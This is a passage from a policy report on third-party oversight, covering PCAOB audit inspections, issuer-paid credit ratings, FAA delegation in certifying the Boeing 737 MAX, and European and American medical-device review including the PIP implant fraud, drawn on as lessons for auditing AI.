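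Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox compared what American auditors did after harsh and mild inspection reports. They looked at auditors' opinions on clients' internal controls. An opinion must be "adverse" if the auditor finds a material weakness, a flaw serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts. The four largest firms gave adverse opinions to 10.0% of clients in 2005 and 1.9% in 2010. The rate also fell, from 19.9% to 3.8%, among clients that later had to correct their accounts. Those clients' controls had evidently failed, so improved controls might not fully explain the decline (DeFond and Lennox, 2015, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*).

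From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on this part of the audit. DeFond and Lennox examined 13,933 opinions for the financial years 2010 to 2013. They related the chance of an adverse opinion to the share of inspected audits with internal-control faults in the auditor's latest inspection report, allowing for lasting differences between audit firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% after a mild report, with faults in 2.7% of inspected audits, and 5.2% after a harsh one, with faults in 38.5%.

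DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that auditors issued more adverse opinions just to please the inspectors. The increase extended to clients whose accounts really were wrong, and inspectors' criticism of other parts of the audit did not lead to a similar increase. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not receive milder reports. Audit fees also rose after harsh reports, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work, although the rise was statistically significant only for the firms inspected every year. The study appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2017.

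Inspections made auditors more careful, but an investor who relied on a clean opinion in 2013 was still taking a considerable risk. That year the four largest firms gave adverse opinions on controls to only 9.0% of the clients that later corrected their accounts, up from 3.8% in 2010. About nine in ten of these companies received a clean opinion on controls that had failed.

Two other studies suggest that the benefits spread beyond the audits that inspectors open. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients without an American listing in 55 countries and found that audits of these companies also improved after the auditor's first inspection. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that inspections reached at different times. According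 to DeFond and Lennox's summary, share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Publishing the inspection results seems to do less. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research in which American auditors did not lose significant market share after bad inspection reports, and interviews in which auditors said their clients took little interest in the details. Other research they cite found that auditors who give an adverse opinion on a client's controls are more likely to be dismissed. Clients were thus readier to punish an auditor for being strict than for being careless. The pressure to improve came from within the firms, where a bad inspection can hold back an auditor's pay and promotion, and from the board, which can impose penalties. A public ranking of AI auditors might have just as little effect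 if developers choose their own auditors.

Inspections are also less effective when auditors can predict them. Audit firms run their own internal inspections, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that audit teams put extra work into the audits their firm was going to check. After a good rating, effort fell back to its old level. Staff at KPMG, another of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworked some of the files beforehand. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams.

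### The latest results

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest audit firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the following shares of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
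| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Four largest combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms, so the combined 8% is about 20 deficient audits out of 256. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its result. Auditors of brokerage firms, whom the board also inspects, have a worse record. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

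George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, doubts that the audits improved as much as the figures did. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he gives a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone produced the four firms' latest drop. If the earlier trend had continued, their rate would have been between 14% and 17%. He also noticed that the four reports were dated from 21 May to 22 July, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed some. He acknowledges that this is speculation, since the process is confidential by law.

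The drop looks less strange in a longer series. The four firms' combined rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, before it rose to 26% in 2022 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). Preliminary findings had also pointed to further improvement in 2025 before most of the present board took office. But the rate doubled in two years and then fell by two-thirds in another two, which probably reflects changes in the inspectors as well as the auditors. In DeFond and Lennox's data, the four largest firms' rate of internal-control deficiencies rose from under 4% to nearly 33% in three years, after the board told its inspectors to look harder. A low rate is reassuring only if the inspectors are still looking as hard as before, and outsiders have few ways to check that.

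### Attempts to abolish and shrink the overseer

Kramer is suspicious partly because of what happened to the board over the preceding year and a half. In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year, according to Accounting Today's *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*. The same clause would have ended the levy on companies and brokers that funds the board, and CFO Dive noted that taxpayers would have paid for oversight instead. Williams, then the board's chair, argued that the SEC would need years to rebuild a skilled inspection staff. The Senate removed the clause.

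The SEC could change the board without new legislation because it appoints and removes the members and approves the board's standards and yearly budget. In 2025 SEC Chairman Paul Atkins forced Williams out and invited candidates for every seat, according to Ho, in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members and kept one. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY partner (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back*, 2026). His experience in a large firm is useful in the job, but it raises the question of who should decide a dispute over EY's inspection. Kramer would like the board to confirm that former EY partners stood aside from any such decision.

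The board's 2026 budget fell 9.4% to $362.1 million and cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42% (Thomson Reuters, *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*, 2026). In August, the board planned to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It has also proposed withdrawing a 2024 rule that would require the largest audit firms to have an outside expert assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

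In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a plan for the years to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, about 12% less than in 2025. The budget still needs the SEC's consent. The PCAOB plans to use inspections to spot poor audits faster and to focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). An overseer of AI auditors could not sensibly adopt that enforcement priority, because people might die before the damage could be demonstrated.

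The board survives with its powers intact but less money. Its supporters see the cuts as government pressure on a watchdog, while Atkins presents them as fiscal discipline. Companies and brokers were due to pay $306 million towards the board's work in 2026, which shows that an industry can finance independent inspectors through a common fund. But this levy did not protect the board from cuts, because the SEC approves the size of the levy along with the budget.

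### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay its bonds. A rating is a forecast, so it is less exact than an audit, and companies generally have no legal duty to get one. But for decades regulators used ratings to limit which bonds banks, insurers and money-market funds could hold, so many issuers needed a rating.

Investors originally paid for ratings through subscriptions. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging corporate bond issuers in 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same corporate bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie used this difference in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), a study of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

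While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Because Moody's had rated the same bonds, a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't easily explain the change. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because the expected fees were higher or the bond was of lower quality. This is unusually direct evidence that changing who pays an expert can change the expert's judgement, even when the expert's name and methods stay the same. The comparison doesn't by itself show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974.

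The conflict became notorious in the financial crisis of 2008, when securities built from home loans collapsed after receiving the highest ratings. A few large banks issued many of these securities and could hire whichever agency offered the best rating. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, that would have created a board under the SEC to assign an agency to give each such security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating but could not have chosen the agency.

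The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, required the SEC to study the idea first. After the study, the SEC was to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using the Senate's version unless it found a better one. In practice, that wording allowed the SEC not to set up any system. Its staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013, but the SEC never wrote the rule.

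Some objections were substantial. Investors might think the government had endorsed an assigned rating. Agencies guaranteed a share of the work might have less reason to do it well, and an assignment board that tried to reward good agencies would have to identify them. A rating on a thirty-year security may take years to prove wrong, so the board could not quickly check its accuracy. The established agencies also had a profitable business to defend, and the SEC had dozens of other Dodd-Frank rules to write. The SEC had no deadline for this rule, so it could keep postponing it without rejecting it. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate these securities.

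## The Boeing 737 MAX: a government check carried out by the manufacturer's own staff

Audit firms and rating agencies depend on their clients for fees. In American aviation the connection is closer, because many of the people who check a new airliner for the government are employees of the company that built it. The check is compulsory, since no airliner can enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves it. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

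### How the FAA delegates its checks

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, and an airworthiness certificate clears each aircraft to fly. For more than 50 years the FAA has delegated part of this certification work to qualified private persons so its own staff can concentrate on new or dangerous features.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers for this. Manufacturers employed and paid many of them, but the FAA chose them, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created a new system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which was fully running by 2009. Under ODA the FAA authorises a company, and an experienced company such as Boeing then appoints and manages the representatives itself. The change spared FAA experts many individual enquiries, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification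 of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing therefore paid the checkers under both systems, but under ODA it also gained the power to choose them. An engineer who had worked under both told The Seattle Times that the older representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they stopped making the decisions the FAA would make, and that this restraint was gone under ODA. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the evidence from Gujarat and from factory labour audits, where who chose the auditor seemed to matter more than who paid.

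The FAA handed over more of the certification work to Boeing as the MAX programme went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. These included safety documents that the FAA had at first kept for itself, on the software later involved in both crashes, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review after the crashes, with specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

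### What MCAS did, and how it grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots. In the original design, MCAS activated only in tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make.

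MCAS responded to an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. In 2015 one of Boeing's FAA representatives asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

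Test flights later showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall, when a wing loses lift at low speed. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a version of MCAS that worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser further. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the limit for each activation had risen from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the full movement took about nine seconds. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor was still wrong, MCAS could activate again.

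One of those managers was Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer. He later told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised.

### How Boeing classified the hazard

Aircraft engineers rank a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rank determines how rare the failure must be. The usual limits are one per 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, one per 10 million for a hazardous one and one per billion for a catastrophic one. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had ranked a false MCAS activation as catastrophic.

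Boeing ranked it as major in normal flight, the National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019, and as hazardous in more extreme conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also questioned how Boeing had met the limit for the hazardous case. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by the chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, which it put at one in 1,000:

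P(failure) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷

The failure itself could then have a probability as high as one in 10,000. The reviewers said this was not a standard way of meeting the rule.

Both rankings were based on the assumption that pilots would quickly notice and correct the problem. FAA guidance allowed them about four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a flight simulator and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 without changing the design. It also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct each one.

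Boeing did not redo the safety analysis when MCAS became more powerful. The reviewers found that the analysis covered Revision C of the software's requirements, but engineers added the low-speed function in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the analysis.

A separate analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. It covered only the case Boeing considered worst, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated that combination as catastrophic and did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS, so it missed that one faulty sensor had become dangerous on its own.

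### What the FAA was told

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines, by contract, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

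In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their meeting minutes that presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. In March 2016, hours after Boeing managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the stronger version until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

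The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff on it. But Boeing had spread its description of the system across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the older 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA specialists could not have learned from these documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing's engineers did not regard the software as novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it.

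At least four of Boeing's FAA representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot during a test flight. A representative raised concerns about this and about false sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots discounted the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, representatives were supposed to try to resolve problems internally first.

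The committee acknowledged that staying silent broke no FAA rule in some of these cases. Boeing's own staff had noticed the weaknesses that later brought down two aircraft. Outside inspectors with less knowledge of the design might have missed them. A duty to report such concerns directly to the FAA might have helped more than another layer of inspection. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA still did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

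### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people.

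On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. In an internal analysis the following month, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more MAX aircraft would crash over the lifetime of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 soon after it left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

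Poor maintenance and the missing log entry contributed to the first crash, but both crashes involved a design that let one bad sensor trigger MCAS repeatedly. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. The FAA let the MAX return in November 2020 with software that compares both sensors and activates MCAS only once each time they detect a high angle.

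### Pressure on the representatives and a thinly staffed regulator

In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Teal and the head of the MAX programme knew about the survey but told the House committee's staff that they did not consider the pressure a significant issue.

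The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 people at the company, or more than 60 for each engineer. The engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had not delegated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new and inexperienced. It also found that the FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, which is where Boeing's assumptions about MCAS failed.

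In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 43% of respondents, and 54% of those in the certification service, did not think the agency delegated certification work appropriately. Of all respondents, 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns. The survey took place after the crashes, and only a quarter of the 7,147 employees responded. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond.

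More FAA engineers might not have been enough. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on two other design questions, the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The FAA's fines were also small relative to Boeing's profits. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations of Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations.

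### Testing the defence of delegation

The practical argument for delegation is that the FAA could not do the work alone. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. To take over that work, the agency would need many more specialists, and the people who know a new aircraft best usually work for its maker. Most aviation authorities in other countries also delegate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that, with adequate oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety".

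Defenders also cite the safety record, which few industries that put lives at risk have matched. U.S. airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, put the number of flights over about a decade at 90 million.

But that record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and many of the aircraft came from designs that the FAA had approved before ODA existed. The House committee noted that the FAA had to ground two Boeing models developed under ODA, the 787, after battery fires in 2013, and the MAX. The MAX had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights, while the reviewers put the worldwide average at one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. That makes the MAX's rate at least five times the average, although two crashes are too few for a precise estimate. The committee did not investigate ODA at other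 manufacturers, so its findings don't show that delegation fails in general.

The reviewers believed that involving FAA specialists with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible because an engineer can recognise reliance on one sensor as a weakness without running an experiment. The record of ordinary flights did not show whether anyone had independently examined this new system. An AI regulator would be even more tempted to delegate, since it would also be short of specialists, and it would have no comparable safety record to rely on.

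### The reform law of 2020

Congress kept delegation but limited it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for its ODA unit and assign its own advisers to them. It may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move flight controls without a pilot's command. The Act also penalises managers who interfere with unit members and protects employees who report safety problems.

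These rules address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but they took effect slowly and with exceptions. For two years, the Act still let the FAA certify aircraft that lacked a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two later MAX models were not ready in time, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. The FAA has since approved one of them, the 737-10, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA certifies B737-10*.

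Two months after the Act passed, the inspector general still doubted that the FAA could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of his office's recommendations, but the office concluded that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*). Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

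The Act also created an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made interference harder. But because the representatives were still Boeing employees, managers could retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings.

### The door plug and the return of Boeing's powers

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel during a repair, and Boeing had no record of removing it. This was a manufacturing fault, whereas the danger from MCAS was part of the aircraft's design.

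The FAA, not Boeing's representatives, had cleared this aircraft to fly. The agency had taken over the final approval of every new MAX in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Its inspectors did not notice that the bolts were missing, because the area was hidden behind the cabin wall. An independent government inspection of a finished product can miss a fault that someone watching the factory might catch. After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, then gradually raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

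From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA made the final checks in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA gave the whole task back to Boeing. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that this followed an eight-month safety review. The FAA said its inspectors and Boeing's staff had been reporting similar findings. Bryan Bedford, the agency's head, added that inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

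The weekly turns were a sensible trial but a weaker test than Gujarat's unannounced back-checks. Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors checked different aircraft, and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results. Similar findings suggest that Boeing's staff were about as strict as the government's while being watched, but they can't reveal faults that both groups missed, such as faults involving hidden bolts.

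These changes concern individual aircraft. Boeing's staff kept their wider role in approving designs, although in 2022 the FAA renewed the company's ODA for three years instead of the five Boeing had requested. In 2025 the FAA renewed it for another three. The FAA also still makes some checks itself before production can expand. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Boeing had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line.

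### Plans for software that learns from data

MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers had written. Aviation standards for such software require developers to trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. This doesn't work for machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. A neural network may contain millions of numbers, and an engineer can't match each one to a requirement.

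The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls "learning assurance". In guidance from March 2024, it expects a developer to define the conditions in which the software will operate and show that the training data represent them. The developer must then show that the software performs well on data it has not seen before. For a system that recognises runways from camera images, the developer would need enough training images showing rain, darkness and glare, and would have to keep other images out of training for the final tests.

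EASA's requirements depend on how much the software does. Level 1 covers software that assists a person, Level 2 covers software that teams up with a person, and Level 3 covers more autonomous systems. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for the first two levels and left the third for later. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It separates software that stops learning before it enters service from software that keeps learning in flight. Regulators can approve a fixed version of software that has stopped learning, but software that keeps learning may change after approval and would need continuing checks.

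Neither agency plans to take the checking away from manufacturers. European companies also use their own engineers to verify compliance, and EASA decides how closely to be involved based on the risk. The MCAS crashes resulted largely from the choice of a single sensor and wrong assumptions about pilots, so better standards for training data would not have prevented them. EASA also wants developers to examine how people will work with the software and what happens when it is wrong. Regulators would have good reason to do that part of the assessment themselves when a system can act against a pilot's commands.

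## Medical devices and medical AI: paid certifiers in Europe, government review in the United States

American aviation regulators leave much of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff, but in both Europe and the United States, people outside the manufacturer review all but the least risky medical devices. In Europe, a maker of pacemakers or scan-reading software hires a private company to certify its product, while in the United States it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose own staff decide. Many companies sell the same device in both markets, so the same product often goes through both reviews.

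### Two routes to market

Europe's certifiers are called notified bodies because national governments designate them and notify the European Commission. *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices*, a comparison of the American, European, Japanese and Chinese systems, describes them as private and for-profit, with national authorities overseeing them. The audit is required, but the manufacturer pays for it and can choose any notified body designated for its kind of product, in any member state. Once it has the certificate, the manufacturer can sell the product throughout the EU.

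The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical trials. Makers of less risky devices usually take the 510(k) route. They must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. About 99% of the FDA's device reviews follow this route, according to *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023).

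Manufacturers pay for American reviews too. When Miller and colleagues wrote, a 510(k) application cost $19,870, or $4,967 for a small business. But the law sets the fee, the company owes it whatever the outcome, and a company that dislikes its reviewer can't go to a rival agency. B in the earlier inequality is therefore close to zero for the individual reviewer. The FDA does face pressure to work quickly, because Congress renews the fees every five years and the agency agrees to targets for review times. That pressure might make a reviewer hurry, but it gives no reason to favour one company over another.

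### Comparing the two systems

Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, reviewed 20 studies of the American and European systems. One series of studies followed 42 applications for high-risk devices reviewed by the FDA's advisory committees. Europe and the United States both approved 23 of the devices, and Europe was first every time, by an average of three and a half years. The FDA rejected seven devices, five of which had European approval. Its reasons included badly designed trials and missing clinical data. For devices on the 510(k) route, another study found that Europe was only about four months faster.

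Early approval helps patients if the device is good, but *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) reports that devices approved in Europe before the United States had a higher risk of later safety alerts and recalls.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of letting the manufacturer choose the checker, because the legal standards also differed. For the riskiest devices, American law required clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. European law at the time mainly required that the device work as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A notified body could have applied the European rules honestly and still passed a device that the FDA would reject. Recalls are also a poor measure of review quality. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021), Dubin, Simon and colleagues found that devices with full premarket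 approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, probably because they are more dangerous to begin with.

European secrecy makes a better comparison difficult. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) compares the evidence behind European and American approvals, but it uses Austrian assessments in place of the clinical data that notified bodies had used, which the researchers could not get. The 2025 scoping review reproduces an email in which the writer refused to share such data because they were commercially sensitive, and called the notified body "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer". The manufacturer is in fact the notified body's client, but the wording suggests that the writer saw the notified body as acting for the manufacturer.

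### The FDA's private reviewers

The FDA also runs a small programme that allows a closer comparison, because private and government reviewers apply the same legal standard to similar products. Since 1997, makers of eligible devices have been able to hire an accredited private reviewer to do the main review of a 510(k) application. The reviewer recommends a decision, and the FDA then has 30 days to make the final one. The programme excludes Class III devices and any device that has no predecessor, sustains life or stays permanently in the body.

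The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers October 2022 to March 2026. Private reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 closed cases. The FDA cleared 203 of these devices and refused nine. Manufacturers withdrew 16 applications, and the remaining five ended in other ways.

The procedure partly explains why private reviewers made 233 recommendations without a single refusal. Reviewers can let the manufacturer fix faults before they make a recommendation, and a company with a hopeless product may give up before the FDA receives the file. The FDA's nine refusals are stronger evidence that reviewers were lenient. In those cases, about 4% of the total, a private reviewer endorsed a device that the government then turned down, even though the reviewer knew that the FDA would look at every recommendation.

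*510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* (Maisel, 2011) found that, for 2003 to 2009, private reviewers had handled 9.9% of the devices that were later recalled and 7.3% of the rest. The odds of a recall were about 1.4 times as high after a private review. The analysis did not adjust for the type of device. Life-sustaining devices had more recalls and were not eligible for private review, which should have made private reviewers look better. But radiology devices also had more recalls, and private reviewers may have handled a large share of those, which would have made them look worse. The figures are some evidence in favor of government review, but they are not conclusive.

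Few manufacturers have used the programme. Its share of applications fell from 9.3% in 2008 to 2.4% in 2020, partly because FDA staff often repeated the private review. In August 2021 the agency withdrew one firm's accreditation because the firm had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer. Two firms handled 244 of the 255 applications that the FDA accepted in the period covered by its latest report.

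Miller and colleagues want to revive the programme. They suggest sending some simpler devices to private reviewers by default, so that FDA staff can concentrate on complicated products such as AI. The FAA makes a similar argument for delegation. FDA staff look at every recommendation before the product goes on sale, a safeguard the FAA lacked with the 737 MAX, but the more of the review they repeat, the less time the programme saves. Thoroughly re-reviewing a random sample, as in Gujarat's back-checks, might keep private reviewers careful while taking less staff time.

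### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its paperwork. About 300,000 women received PIP implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). PIP had a valid European certificate from its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland.

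TÜV Rheinland had to examine the implant's design file and PIP's quality system, meaning the procedures meant to keep production in line with the design. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Employees hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. In those years, TÜV Rheinland neither tested the implants nor examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

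French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A decade earlier, an FDA inspector had visited the same factory because PIP was selling saline implants in the United States, and the agency had warned the company about serious manufacturing faults. Those faults concerned a different product, and the French authorities had also missed the silicone fraud for years. Still, both times government inspectors found problems at a factory that a paid certifier had approved.

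TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. Even an honest auditor could have missed the deception, because a thorough check would have cost more and annoyed the client, and the rules did not clearly require one.

PIP went bankrupt, so its victims sued the certifier. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. German courts had rejected every such claim, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. One German claimant, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. Her case reached Germany's highest civil court, which asked the EU's court what the law required of a notified body.

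In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take the necessary steps to find out. The court also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

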